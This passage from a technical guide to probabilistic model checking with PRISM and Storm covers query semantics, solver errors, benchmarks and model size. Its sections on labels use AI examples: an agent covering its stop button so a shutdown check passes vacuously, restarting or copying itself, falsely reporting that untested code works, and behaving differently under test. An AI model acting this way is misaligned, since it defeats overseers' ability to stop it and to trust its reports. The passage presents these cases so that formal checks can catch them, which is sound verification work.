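`A` covers every path under every policy, so a single possible collision makes the first claim false, and PRISM then displays a path that leads to one. Its counterpart `E` only requires at least one path to satisfy the formula, so `E [ G !"collision" ]` is true even of a robot that can only go fast. An engineer can use the fourth row to check whether some policy surely avoids collisions. A minimum of zero is enough, because the sure and almost-sure grades coincide for safety properties.

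On its own, `P<=0.005 [ F "collision" ]` means that every policy keeps the collision risk at or below 0.005, but inside `multi(...)` it means only that some policy does. At the doorway, the first claim is false and the second is true. The policy that gives the answer of 5.95 steps randomly chooses to go fast about one time in twelve. Without randomness or memory, the robot would have only two policies to choose from, one too risky and the other taking ten steps on average.

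The average duration in the sixth row runs until `s>0`, when the robot has either got through or collided. If the property used `F "through"` instead, the maximum would be infinite, because one fast robot in 91 never gets through and PRISM treats an expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1.

The long-run figure of 1.1% is also easy to misread, because it is an average across robots. Under the worst policy, one robot in 91 stays in the collision state forever and the others never enter it. The table lists Storm because PRISM's similar operator, `S`, works only for Markov chains.

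When the policy is fixed, PRISM can compute a conditional probability as a ratio, as in the eighth row. In an MDP, different policies might maximise the numerator and the denominator. Storm has a conditional operator for this case, written with two vertical bars between the event and the condition. Volk and colleagues apply it to their orchard game, where the players' best chance of winning is 0.63 overall but 0.32 given that the raven comes within one step of the orchard. The same operator could express a claim in a safety case, such as "if the main sensor fails, the robot still stops".

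The last row tests the sure grade by replacing chance with an opponent. The players named in double angle brackets cooperate against everyone else. The claim is false because the opponent can keep a slow robot waiting forever. The same notation can express claims about real adversaries, such as a user who tries to provoke an assistant into breaking its rules. These games need PRISM-games, a separate extension of PRISM whose current version, 3.2.1, dates from January 2024.

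### Models with missing information

Both tools accept more than Markov chains and MDPs:

| Kind of model | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, in steps or in continuous time | Yes | Yes |
| MDP | Yes | Yes |
| Markov automaton, with choices and random delays | No | Yes |
| Probabilistic timed automaton, with clocks | Yes | After translation to an MDP |
| Partially observable MDP | Yes | Yes |
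| Interval Markov chain or interval MDP | Yes | Yes |
| Parametric model, with unknown constants | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic game | In PRISM-games | In Tempest, a tool built on Storm |

In an *interval MDP*, each transition probability is known only to lie in a range. If the robot's wheels may be worn, the fast command becomes

`[fast] s=0 -> [0.88,0.9]:(s'=1) + [0.01,0.03]:(s'=2) + 0.09:(s'=0);`

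and the query becomes `Pmaxmax=? [ F "collision" ]`. The first "max" ranges over policies and the second over the possible probabilities. The answer is 0.033, the true risk with worn wheels, which the original model missed.

A parametric model has an unknown constant instead of a range. If a fast attempt ends in a collision with probability x and leaves the robot still waiting with probability 0.09, a robot that always goes fast collides with probability x/0.91, so a bound of 0.02 holds as long as x is at most 0.0182. The engineer can use this limit to decide how accurately to measure x. For an MDP, the corresponding formula is usually too large to use.

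PRISM restricts the properties it can check for partially observable MDPs, which can model a robot with limited sensors. It doesn't accept step bounds for these models, although a deadline makes many of these problems decidable. The modeller can instead add an observable step counter and end the run when the counter reaches the deadline. PRISM also requires the target of a query to be observable, so `F "bump"` isn't valid if the robot's sensors can't distinguish a bump from ordinary waiting. The modeller can fix this by adding an inspection at the end of the run, which reveals the bump only after the robot has made all its decisions. PRISM can currently build models that combine limited sensors with interval probabilities, but it can't check them.

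### Which queries have mature support

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of QComp 2023, a comparison of verification tools by their developers. It describes support for basic queries on basic models as "broad and mature". These queries include the probability of reaching a state and expected costs in Markov chains and MDPs, which cover most of the table of claims. The paper describes support for more advanced properties and models as still in its infancy.

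LTL was the best supported of the advanced group. To check an LTL formula, a tool first translates it into an automaton, a machine that follows the path and keeps track of the formula. About ten years earlier, PRISM's translation produced an automaton with 4 states for one fairness requirement and over 10,000 states for two, and it did not finish within a week for three. Newer translators have largely removed this obstacle.

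Results for multi-objective queries were less reliable. The organisers ran 46 queries about reachability and total rewards on PRISM, Storm and a third tool, EPMC. On 12 of them, the tools disagreed about whether any policy could meet all the targets. The organisers kept these queries in the comparison because finding the right answers was "not trivial". Two tools ran 20 multi-objective queries about long-run behaviour and agreed on all of them. An engineer whose safety case depends on a trade-off between risk and performance has good reason to check the result with more than one tool.

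Both tools have since gained features relevant to safety claims. PRISM 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, added discounted rewards and full support for total rewards. It also added counterexamples for claims like the one in the table's first row, which are available when PRISM stores the model state by state. It can also save a policy with the Markov chain that the policy produces, so an engineer can check further properties of that policy.

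Storm's developers added discounted properties in September 2025, along with an option to save the policy found by a multi-objective query. In March 2026, Storm 1.12.0 extended interval checking to Markov chains, and in May Storm 1.13.0 added step-bounded properties of interval models. The current version, Storm 1.14.0, came out on 20 August 2026 and completed support for UMB, a binary file format for models. PRISM also reads and writes UMB files, which makes it easier to give both tools the same model.

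Computing conditional probabilities has also become faster. The older method transforms the MDP so that an ordinary reachability query gives the answer, but the transformed model is often very hard to solve. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that was up to several orders of magnitude faster on its benchmarks. According to *noDice* (2026), Storm now includes a method that finds the conditional probability by repeatedly halving the range that can contain it.

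### Combining sure and almost-sure demands

Neither tool's documentation describes a query for a policy that must satisfy one property surely and another almost surely. PRISM's `multi(...)` accepts probabilities and expected rewards, but not the `A` operator. PRISM-games accepts almost-sure reachability constraints alongside other objectives, and Storm can handle several LTL objectives in order of priority. None of these options distinguishes a path that cannot happen from one that can happen but has probability zero.

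If the sure demand is a safety property, the distinction makes no difference, so an engineer can write

`multi(P>=1 [ G !"collision" ], P>=1 [ F "through" ])`

which is true at the doorway.

For a liveness property, the same approach can give a misleading answer. For the robot that must surely get through or withdraw, the query `multi(Pmax=? [ F "through" ], P>=1 [ F "ended" ])` has the value 1 if the label "ended" marks both outcomes. Always going slowly achieves this value, but that policy still allows an endless wait. The engineer can fix this by adding a counter to the model that forces the robot to withdraw after a set number of failed attempts. The engineer has to choose that limit, and the tool can then find the best policy for it.

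### What a label has to contain

A label in PRISM is a true-or-false expression over the model's variables. "Collision" was easy to define because the model has a state for it. Claims about AI agents often concern things that have no variable until the modeller invents one.

The claim **"causes no serious harm"** could be written as `P<=0.001 [ F<=1000 "harm" ]`. The modeller first has to decide which events count as harm and how severe they must be. A model with a single collision state can't distinguish a brushed sleeve from a broken hip, so it needs another variable for speed or injury. The model also can't count an injury that appears only after the period it covers.

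The formula also counts all harm in the model, while the claim covers only harm that the robot causes. Suppose 2 in 1,000 visitors fall in a corridor even when no robot is there. A robot that has no effect on anybody would then fail the 0.001 bound. The engineer could subtract the probability of a fall in a second model without the robot, but this gives only the net effect. A robot that prevented one fall for each one it caused would appear harmless. To count only the falls that the robot causes, the engineer needs to add a variable that records them and a rule for when to set it.

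**"Accepts shutdown."** Here PRISM can check every reachable state at once:

`filter(forall, "stop_signal" => P>=0.999 [ F<=5 "off" ])`

This means that whenever the agent receives a stop signal, it is off within five steps with probability at least 0.999. Suppose that a trained agent always begins by covering the stop button. In the Markov chain for that agent, no reachable state contains a stop signal, so the claim is true. The query `filter(count, "stop_signal")`, which counts the reachable states with a signal, would return zero and expose the problem. A better label is "the operator wants the agent to stop", with a separate variable for whether the signal gets through, because the agent that covers the button then fails the check.

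The label "off" can fail in a similar way. An agent that switches off at step five and restarts at step six satisfies the formula. To exclude this, the target should be a state from which the agent stays off, which PCTL can express as `P>=1 [ G "off" ]`. If the agent can start copies of itself, the model also needs to track the copies.

**"Does not deceive its user."** Suppose a coding assistant can test a program before telling the user whether it works. One program in ten is broken, and the test misses 2% of the broken ones but never fails a working one. Three labels seem reasonable for a deceptive report: the assistant says the program works when it is broken, when it failed the test, or when it has not passed the test. The table gives the probability of each for three assistants.

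| Assistant | Program is broken | Test failed | No passed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test and reports the result | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the test but always reports success | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Never runs the test and always reports success | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The first label counts the test's mistakes against the honest assistant. Under the second, an assistant can get a perfect score by never looking at the evidence. The third is the best for this example, but it doesn't cover true statements chosen to mislead, because the model has no variable for what the user believes. None of the labels refers to intent, either. An assistant that misreads a failed test and one that conceals the failure pass through the same states unless the modeller adds a variable for what the assistant believed the result was. Someone would then have to work out how to measure that variable in a language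 model.

### Claims that compare several runs

Some claims can't be written in PCTL even when all the necessary labels exist, because they depend on how runs compare. Suppose an assistant knows whether a patient is ill, and a caller asks whether she is free on Tuesday. The assistant says yes with probability 0.3 if she is ill and 0.7 if she isn't. Neither answer mentions her health, but a caller who thought she was equally likely to be ill or well should lower the probability of illness to 0.3 on hearing "yes". To reveal nothing about her health, the assistant must say yes with the same probability in both cases.

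Computer scientists call requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. PCTL cannot state this one, because each of its bounds compares a probability in one state with a fixed number. A formula could require the probability to be 0.5 in both cases, but it couldn't require the two to be equal whatever their value. LTL can't state it either, since an LTL formula is true or false of a single path. A more recent logic, HyperPCTL, has variables that stand for different starting states, so its formulas can require the probabilities from two starting states to be equal.

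When the policy is fixed, PRISM can often answer the question without a new logic. If the engineer gives the model two initial states, one for each diagnosis, then

`filter(range, P=? [ F "says_yes" ], "init")`

returns the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. For an assistant that gives a single yes-or-no answer, the answer reveals nothing exactly when the two ends are equal. An assistant with more possible answers needs a check for each of them, and over a long conversation the number of possible sequences grows quickly.

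Comparing the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies doesn't establish that an assistant's answer is independent of a patient's diagnosis. Suppose the assistant can see the diagnosis and is free to give either answer. For both diagnoses, the maximum probability of "yes" is 1 and the minimum is 0, even though under one of the policies the assistant says "yes" exactly when the patient is ill.

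The claim that an agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested has this form too. An engineer can start one copy of the model in a test and another in ordinary use, then compare the probabilities of a prohibited action. The comparison requires a fixed policy and a variable for the cues the agent could use to recognise a test. If the engineer leaves out those cues, the two copies are identical, and the probabilities match even if the real agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

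## How the tools compute an answer and how often it is wrong

A tool such as PRISM normally approximates a probability, like the 1/91 in the doorway model, by repeating a simple calculation until the result barely changes. This works well for the doorway model. On some other models, the result barely changes between steps while it is still far from the correct value, so the tool stops too early and reports a wrong probability without a warning.

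### One check, step by step

When an engineer enters `Pmax=? [ F "collision" ]`, the tool first builds the model by starting in the initial state and following every available command until it finds no new states. In the doorway example, it finds three states.

Next, it searches the graph of possible moves for states whose probability must be 0 or 1. Here the collision state has probability 1 and the through state 0, so only the waiting state's probability is left to compute. This search does no arithmetic with probabilities, so rounding errors can't affect it. For a claim such as `P>=1 [ F "through" ]`, the graph search alone gives the answer and the tool can stop. The numerical problems described below therefore don't affect sure and almost-sure guarantees.

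For the waiting state, the tool has to solve the equation that gave 1/91 earlier,

x = max(0.01 + 0.09x, 0.9x).

A larger model has one such equation for each undecided state, and each equation may refer to many other states. Researchers call them *Bellman equations*.

*Value iteration* starts with x = 0 and repeatedly puts the latest estimate into the right-hand side:

| Round | Fast | Slow | New estimate |
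|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0109 | 0.009 | 0.0109 |
| 3 | 0.010981 | 0.00981 | 0.010981 |

The true value is about 0.010989, so three rounds leave an error of only 8 × 10⁻⁶.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) explains that the estimate after round k is the probability of reaching the target within k steps. A tool can therefore answer a question about `F<=10` by running ten rounds, without checking whether the estimate has settled. If there is no deadline, the tool needs a rule for when to stop. Since the estimates rise towards the true value, stopping too early understates the probability. If the target is a collision, this error makes the system look safer than it is.

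### Other ways to solve the equations

*Policy iteration* improves a policy instead of an estimate. Suppose it starts with the policy of always going slowly, whose collision probability is 0. Going fast once and slowly afterwards would raise this to 0.01, so the algorithm switches to always going fast and solves x = 0.01 + 0.09x, which gives 1/91. Going slowly once and fast afterwards would lower this to 0.9/91, so no switch raises the probability and the algorithm stops. It always finishes because every switch improves the policy and there are only finitely many policies without memory or randomness.

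*Linear programming* treats the equation as a set of constraints and finds the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies both x ≥ 0.01 + 0.09x and x ≥ 0.9x, which is again 1/91. It runs in polynomial time, while the other two methods can take exponential time on the worst models.

All three find the probability of reaching a set of states, so a tool has to convert an LTL formula into a reachability problem. Suppose the robot must pick up a parcel and then get through the doorway, written F (parcel ∧ F through). The automaton for this formula has three states: "no parcel yet", "has parcel" and "done". The tool combines the robot's model with the automaton to make a larger model, whose states each pair a model state with an automaton state. A path satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches a pair containing "done".

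A formula such as G F charged is harder to check because no finite path can show that it holds. The tool looks for *end components*, sets of states in which some policy can keep the system forever while visiting every state in the set again and again. If an end component contains a state with a full battery, a robot that reaches it can satisfy the formula by staying there. The tool then computes the probability that the robot reaches such a set.

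### Why a small change does not mean a small error

Value iteration usually stops when a round changes every estimate by less than a threshold, often 10⁻⁶. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) points out that this threshold has no formal relation to the error in the answer.

Suppose each round multiplies the remaining error by a factor c. If the last round changed the estimate by d, the remaining error is

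d · c / (1 − c).

At the doorway, c is 0.09, so the error is about a tenth of the last change and the stopping rule is stricter than necessary. With c = 0.9, the error is nine times the last change.

A robot might collide with probability 10⁻⁷ on each attempt, get through with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stay where it is and try again. Colliding and getting through are equally likely, so the robot eventually collides with probability 1/2. The first round of value iteration raises the estimated collision probability from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the threshold, so the tool would stop and report 10⁻⁷ instead of 1/2.

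PRISM partly protects against this. According to its *Solution methods and options*, the default rule compares each change with the size of the estimate, and PRISM reports an error if it has not stopped after 10,000 rounds. For this robot, it would reach that limit and report the error. But a relative rule can also stop too early. Quatmann and Katoen describe a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75. With an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. With 10⁻⁸ they returned 0.7497, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not have told how much closer that was.

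Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem by discounting. If the discount factor is γ, c is at most γ, so a tool can calculate in advance how small the last change must be. With γ = 0.99, the error is at most 99 times the last change. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) proves value iteration correct for discounted rewards using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The result doesn't extend to ordinary collision probabilities, which aren't discounted.

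### A model that defeats floating-point arithmetic

Tools usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so most calculations involve some rounding. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of models on which every floating-point method eventually fails.

From the start state, the system moves at random into one of two chains, one positive and one negative, each n states long. In each state of a chain, the policy can step or jump. A step moves the system one state further along with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the start state. A jump takes it to the end of one of the two chains, each with probability 1/2, and ends the run. The quantity to compute is the probability that the run finishes at the positive end.

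A policy that always jumps achieves 1/2. The best policy steps everywhere except in the last state before the negative end, where it jumps. It is equally likely to reach the last state before either end. From there, it wins with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it starts again on the positive side and loses on the negative side. Winning is therefore twice as likely as losing, so the highest probability of winning is 2/3. By symmetry, the lowest is 1/3.

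Value iteration has difficulty here because the system nearly always returns to the start. With n = 20, a run under the best policy finishes before its next return only about once in 350,000 tries. Value iteration soon finds the value of 1/2 that comes from jumping. The advantage of stepping has to spread back along the chain, halving at every state, so it first reaches the start as a gain of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the stopping rule treats as no change.

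For n = 20, ordinary value iteration in Storm returned 0.247 for the lowest probability and 0.500 for the highest. It gave the same wrong answers in mcsta, the Modest toolset's model checker. If the positive end stood for an accident, a claim that the risk is at most 0.6 would have passed the check, even though some policy has a risk of 0.667.

Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their implementations failed too. Storm's policy iteration was correct to within 0.01 only up to n = 20. The nine floating-point linear programming solvers that Hartmanns and colleagues tried were correct only up to limits between n = 18 and n = 34. Beyond those limits, most gave about 1/2 for both questions. Tightening the amount by which one solver, Gurobi, lets a solution violate the constraints from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ raised its limit from 18 to 28, but at every tolerance tested, some larger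 n still produced a wrong answer.

Methods that bound the answer from both sides gave correct results but became extremely slow. For large enough n, they can't finish because each improvement is smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Storm's exact arithmetic was correct but took more time.

A small error in the value of one policy can also make policy iteration miss a much better policy. Suppose a tool is computing the maximum probability that a robot collides. The robot can choose a door, where it collides with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets through, or a side passage. Each try at the passage ends in a collision with probability δ/2, succeeds with probability δ/2 and otherwise returns the robot to the choice. Always choosing the passage leads to a collision with probability 0.5, but trying it once and then using the door raises the risk from 0.1 to only 0.1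 + 0.4δ. If δ is 10⁻⁶, an equation solver accurate to 10⁻⁶ can miss this difference, and policy iteration then reports a maximum risk of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Hartmanns and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that the final error can be far larger than the solver's.

### Results on 80 benchmark problems

These examples are artificial, so the same study also measured how often the tools give wrong answers on models that other researchers had built for other purposes. The study started with several hundred problems and kept the 144 on which at least one method needed more than five seconds and at least one finished within two minutes. It used 80 of these, chosen by hand for variety. Fifty came from a standard collection of case studies, 18 were models of robots or other agents moving on grids, and 12 had end components that cause trouble for some algorithms. The set had 35 questions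 about probabilities and 45 about expected rewards. Each run had a time limit of 15 minutes.

Seventy-one of the problems had a reference answer, and a result counted as wrong if it differed from that answer by more than 0.1%. The user-set stopping threshold for ordinary value iteration was 10⁻⁶, so its wrong answers were off by more than a thousand times that threshold.

| Method | Wrong in Storm | Wrong in mcsta |
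|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Rational search, with exact arithmetic | 0 | Not available |

Among the problems with a reference answer, ordinary value iteration was thus wrong on about 7% in Storm and 10% in mcsta. These rates are probably too high for small, simple models, since the study excluded problems that every method solved quickly. They may be too low for other uses. The study included a separate set of 200 problems from a program that estimates a running system's current risk from its sensor readings, and ordinary value iteration was wrong on many of them. This risk is a conditional probability, and the standard way of computing it adds many transitions back to the start, much as in the two-chain model.

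The mcsta column shows that a tool can give wrong answers even when its algorithm is correct. The three middle methods have all been proved correct, yet two of them gave more wrong answers in mcsta than the method they were meant to replace. The paper attributes this at least partly to bugs in the way mcsta simplifies end components.

The other approaches did not do better overall. Policy iteration gave between 3 and 10 wrong answers with most of the approximate equation solvers, and none with two others. Gurobi, the fastest linear programming solver, gave one wrong answer but solved only 47 problems correctly in Storm, compared with 74 for ordinary value iteration. It gave 9 wrong answers with the loosest tolerance tested and none with the tightest. Linear programming's better worst-case running time didn't help on these models.

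### Bounding the answer from both sides

The middle rows of the table are three ways to add an upper bound to value iteration's lower bound.

**Interval iteration**, which Haddad and Monmege introduced in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, runs value iteration from 0 and from 1 to get lower and upper bounds on the true value. When the bounds are less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, their midpoint is within 10⁻⁶ of the true value. At the doorway, ordinary value iteration with an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶ stops after 5 rounds, while interval iteration needs 45. The upper bound falls slowly at first (0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on) because the slow action lowers it by only a tenth each round. On the model where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, interval iteration found the right answer after about 300,000 rounds.

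To prepare the model, the tool also merges each end component into a single state and removes the actions that stay inside it. Without this step, if the robot could choose to stay put, the upper estimate for the waiting state would never drop below 1, because staying put leaves the estimate unchanged. mcsta seems to have got this step wrong.

Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, **sound value iteration**, derives the upper bound from the runs that are still undecided. After one step, a robot that always goes fast has collided with probability 0.01 and is still waiting with probability 0.09. A waiting robot faces the same risk again, so the total risk is 0.01/(1 − 0.09), or exactly 1/91. In a larger Markov chain, the method calculates this ratio for every undecided state, and the smallest and largest ratios bound the remaining risk. MDPs need an extra safeguard because the best policy may change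 as the bounds improve. On 130 benchmark problems, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration. It also needs no initial upper bound, which is hard to find for expected rewards.

**Optimistic value iteration** runs ordinary value iteration first, then guesses a slightly higher number for each state and tests the guesses with one more round. If no number rises, every guess is an upper bound on the true value. At the doorway, a guess of 0.011 becomes 0.01099, so the true value is at most 0.011. A guess of 0.01098 becomes 0.010988, so the tool rejects it and goes back to improving the lower estimate. The test is valid because raising the inputs to a round never lowers its outputs. Value iteration starts at 0, below the guess, so it never rises above the guess. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's tests, this method usually added less than 50% to the running time. Ordinary value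 iteration gave wrong answers on many of the problems where it added much more.

Each of these methods can need exponentially many updates, even for a Markov chain. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer for Markov chains. It guesses the values of a few well-chosen states and checks the guesses. The gain in practice was modest. Out of 474 examples, the new method was the fastest on 86, by 27% or more on average, and some older method was faster on 83.

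The proofs behind all these methods assume exact arithmetic. A tool can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower estimate down and every upper estimate up. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this for reachability probabilities in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, and proved the result correct in Isabelle/HOL, from the definition of an MDP down to the low-level code. They built the code into mcsta, where its speed was competitive with unverified tools. They had good reason not to rely on hand-written proofs, since the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains a mistake that affects only 1 of 78 benchmark models.

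Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction, but the fractions can become very long. Rational search repeatedly turns a floating-point estimate into a nearby fraction and tests whether that fraction solves the equations. In the 2026 study it never gave a wrong answer, but it solved only 25 of the 80 problems. Exact policy iteration solved about 50 when Storm split the models into smaller parts. Few safety cases need an exact answer, because the model's probabilities are usually estimates themselves. A proven upper bound is enough, even if it is slightly too high.

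PRISM still uses ordinary value iteration by default for MDPs, and this method is not sound for questions without a deadline. The option `-ii` switches on interval iteration. Quatmann and Katoen reported in 2018 that Storm also used ordinary value iteration by default. Storm now includes all three sound methods, and an engineer who needs a guaranteed bound should select one explicitly. The 2026 study recommends optimistic value iteration as a sensible first choice, though no method was best on every model.

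### Certificates that a separate program can check

A reviewer can also check an answer without trusting the tool that produced it. For the claim that the collision probability at the doorway is at most 0.011, the evidence can be three numbers: 0.011 for the waiting state, 0 for the through state and 1 for the collision state. The reviewer applies one round of value iteration to them. In the waiting state, going fast gives 0.01099 and going slowly gives 0.0099. Neither is above 0.011, so the claim holds for every policy, by the same argument as in optimistic value iteration.

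*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates for upper and lower bounds on probabilities and expected rewards. For a lower bound, the certificate includes a step count for each state as well as a probability, to show that the actions supporting the probability can lead to the target. Without the step counts, if the robot could stay put, a probability of 1 for the waiting state would pass the check, since staying put gives 1 again. The upper bound is enough to support a claim that the risk of harm is low, but a claim that the robot will probably finish its task needs the lower bound.

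Researchers extended Storm to produce certificates and wrote a separate checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The checker uses exact fractions, and it rejected many of the first certificates because ordinary rounding had made them invalid. Rounding in the safe direction and damping each update fixed most of these cases. Using two methods, exact policy iteration and a modified interval iteration, the researchers certified about nine in ten of their benchmark problems. The certificates also helped them find bugs in Storm.

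With exact policy iteration, producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as an ordinary check. With interval iteration, it took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Running the verified checker as well roughly doubled the total time for the exact method, largely because the checker was slow at reading its input files. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a PRISM program into a list of states and transitions, so a bug there could still produce a valid certificate for the wrong model. Certificate generation usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million states.

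## How large a model the tools can handle

Certificate generation usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million states, and a model can exceed that with very few variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations of values, about 1.07 billion. Each further variable doubles the number, though it may add only a line or two to the PRISM program. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. Combinations the system can never reach don't count as states, but the reachable ones are usually still numerous enough to cause problems.

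Components that run in parallel multiply states in the same way. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, mention Aspnes and Herlihy's consensus algorithm, in which several processes flip coins and move a shared counter up or down until they all agree on one of two outcomes. PRISM's model of it has a constant K that sets how far the counter must drift. With K = 2, it grows like this:

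| Processes | States | Memory for one number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | 2 kB |
| 4 | 22,656 | 181 kB |
| 6 | 1,258,240 | 10 MB |
| 8 | 61,018,112 | 488 MB |
| 10 | 2,761,248,768 | 22 GB |

The tool also has to store the transitions. Ten processes have about 23 billion of them, which take up about 276 GB at 12 bytes each. If a computer handles a billion transitions a second, one round of value iteration takes 23 seconds, and the 10,000 rounds that PRISM allows by default take 64 hours. Language models are even harder to handle, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token replies.

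### Worst-case complexity

Theorists measure how hard a question is by how the time needed to answer it grows with the number of states and transitions and with the length of the formula.

| Question | Worst case | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of reaching a state in an MDP | Polynomial time | Memory usually runs out first |
| PCTL formula in an MDP | Polynomial in the model, linear in the formula | About one reachability check per operator |
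| LTL formula in a Markov chain | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the formula | Feasible for short formulas |
| LTL formula in an MDP | Polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in the formula | Feasible for many short formulas |
| Stochastic game with players moving in turn | NP ∩ coNP, and quasipolynomial time since October 2026 | Iterative methods often work, without a good worst-case bound |
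| Partially observable MDP, with a deadline no longer than the number of states | PSPACE-complete | Known algorithms may need exponential time |
| Partially observable MDP, probability threshold, no deadline | Undecidable | Tools can give bounds, but no method always settles the question |

The length of an LTL formula matters so much because a doubly exponential bound such as 2^(2ⁿ) already exceeds four billion at n = 5. The polynomial entries refer to the size of the finished model, but even plain reachability takes time exponential in the length of the PRISM program in the worst case.

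Games matter here partly because one method for shrinking models turns an MDP into a game. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a faster way to solve games. The values of a game solve a set of Bellman equations, like those for the doorway, and value iteration can need exponentially many rounds to approach them. The new algorithm keeps a box that contains the solution and cuts every side to seven eighths of its length in each round, so it needs only 104 rounds to shrink the sides from 1 to a millionth. The slowest part is deciding which face of the box to move. To do this, the algorithm solves problems with half as many unknowns and combines many weak answers by majority vote.

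*Quasipolynomial* time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. OpenAI published another quasipolynomial algorithm for stochastic games in the same month. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the bound for OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a constant times (log L)², where L is the length of the input. If the constant is 1, the bound for an input a million bits long is about 10¹²⁰ steps, so the bound alone gives engineers no reason to expect that they can solve larger games.

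Lu and colleagues went further for games with few random states. Their method replaces a random state with an end point of unknown value, solves the simpler game, and then works out the value. Each removal roughly squares the running time, so a game of size N with k random states takes N^O(2ᵏ) time, which is polynomial for any fixed k. The case with no random states includes games in which two players compete over a long-run average payoff. Parity games, the standard form for LTL conditions against an opponent, reduce to these games, so they can also be solved in polynomial time. However, a model of an unreliable robot may have a random state for nearly every action, and with ten random states the exponent contains a factor of 1,024. In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina described solving general stochastic games in polynomial time as an open problem.

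### Lower bounds that lost their support

A *conditional lower bound* is a proof that no algorithm can run faster than a certain speed unless some hypothesis is false. Several such bounds for MDPs and games assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which says roughly that no algorithm for logic puzzles with long clauses is much faster than trying every assignment. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis and a weaker one in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

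The affected bounds apply to questions with many targets. Suppose an engineer has k goals and wants to know, for each one, whether the agent has a plan that reaches it. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) argues that in an MDP with m transitions this takes time proportional to k × m, the same as starting from scratch for each goal. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) has a similar bound for reaching the goals in a given order against an opponent, and *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) has one for visiting every goal infinitely often.

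SETH no longer supports any of these bounds, but they could still be true. Those in the 2016 and 2018 papers also follow from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which says that finding two lists with no 1 in the same position, among n lists of zeros and ones, takes about n² time. SETH implied this conjecture, so refuting SETH removes one reason to believe it but doesn't disprove it. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) removed a second reason by disproving another hypothesis that supported the conjecture, using an algorithm found almost entirely by AI.

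Other bounds rest on conjectures about multiplying matrices or finding triangles in graphs. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (2016) gives such bounds for MDPs with Rabin conditions, a standard class of long-run requirements. SETH's failure does not affect these bounds, but they apply only to "combinatorial" algorithms, which roughly means those that avoid algebraic shortcuts. Fischer points out that the recent refutations all used algebraic algorithms, so we can now infer rather less about what is possible from a bound that excludes them.

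None of this changes much for an engineer with a single collision state, because almost-sure reachability of one goal already has a near-linear algorithm. Some verification tools call programs that solve logic problems, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithms will never beat the method those programs use in practice.

### Sizes reached in published tests

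In 2019, the first QComp competition ran nine tools on 100 basic problems. Hensel and colleagues, who develop Storm, report that it solved more of them than the other general-purpose model checkers and was generally faster. Storm's usual engine is *explicit*, which means it stores every state and transition separately, so it stops when memory runs out.

The model checker mcsta can move part of the model to disk. Disk is slower than main memory, so mcsta splits the model into parts and works on one at a time. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) tested this method on models of up to 3.5 billion states in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP Using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*.

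In *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Processes Using MTBDDs and the Kronecker Representation* (2000), de Alfaro, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used decision diagrams to handle, in seconds, models with about 10³⁰ states, which is more than any computer could list. The result holds only for certain classes of system and for questions that a search of the possible moves can answer.

### Decision diagrams

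A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and stores identical parts only once. For example, a table showing whether an odd number of 30 sensors are on would need 1.07 billion rows. A decision diagram needs 59 tests, because after each sensor the rest of the diagram depends only on whether the count so far is odd. To represent probabilities, the flowchart ends in numbers instead of yes or no.
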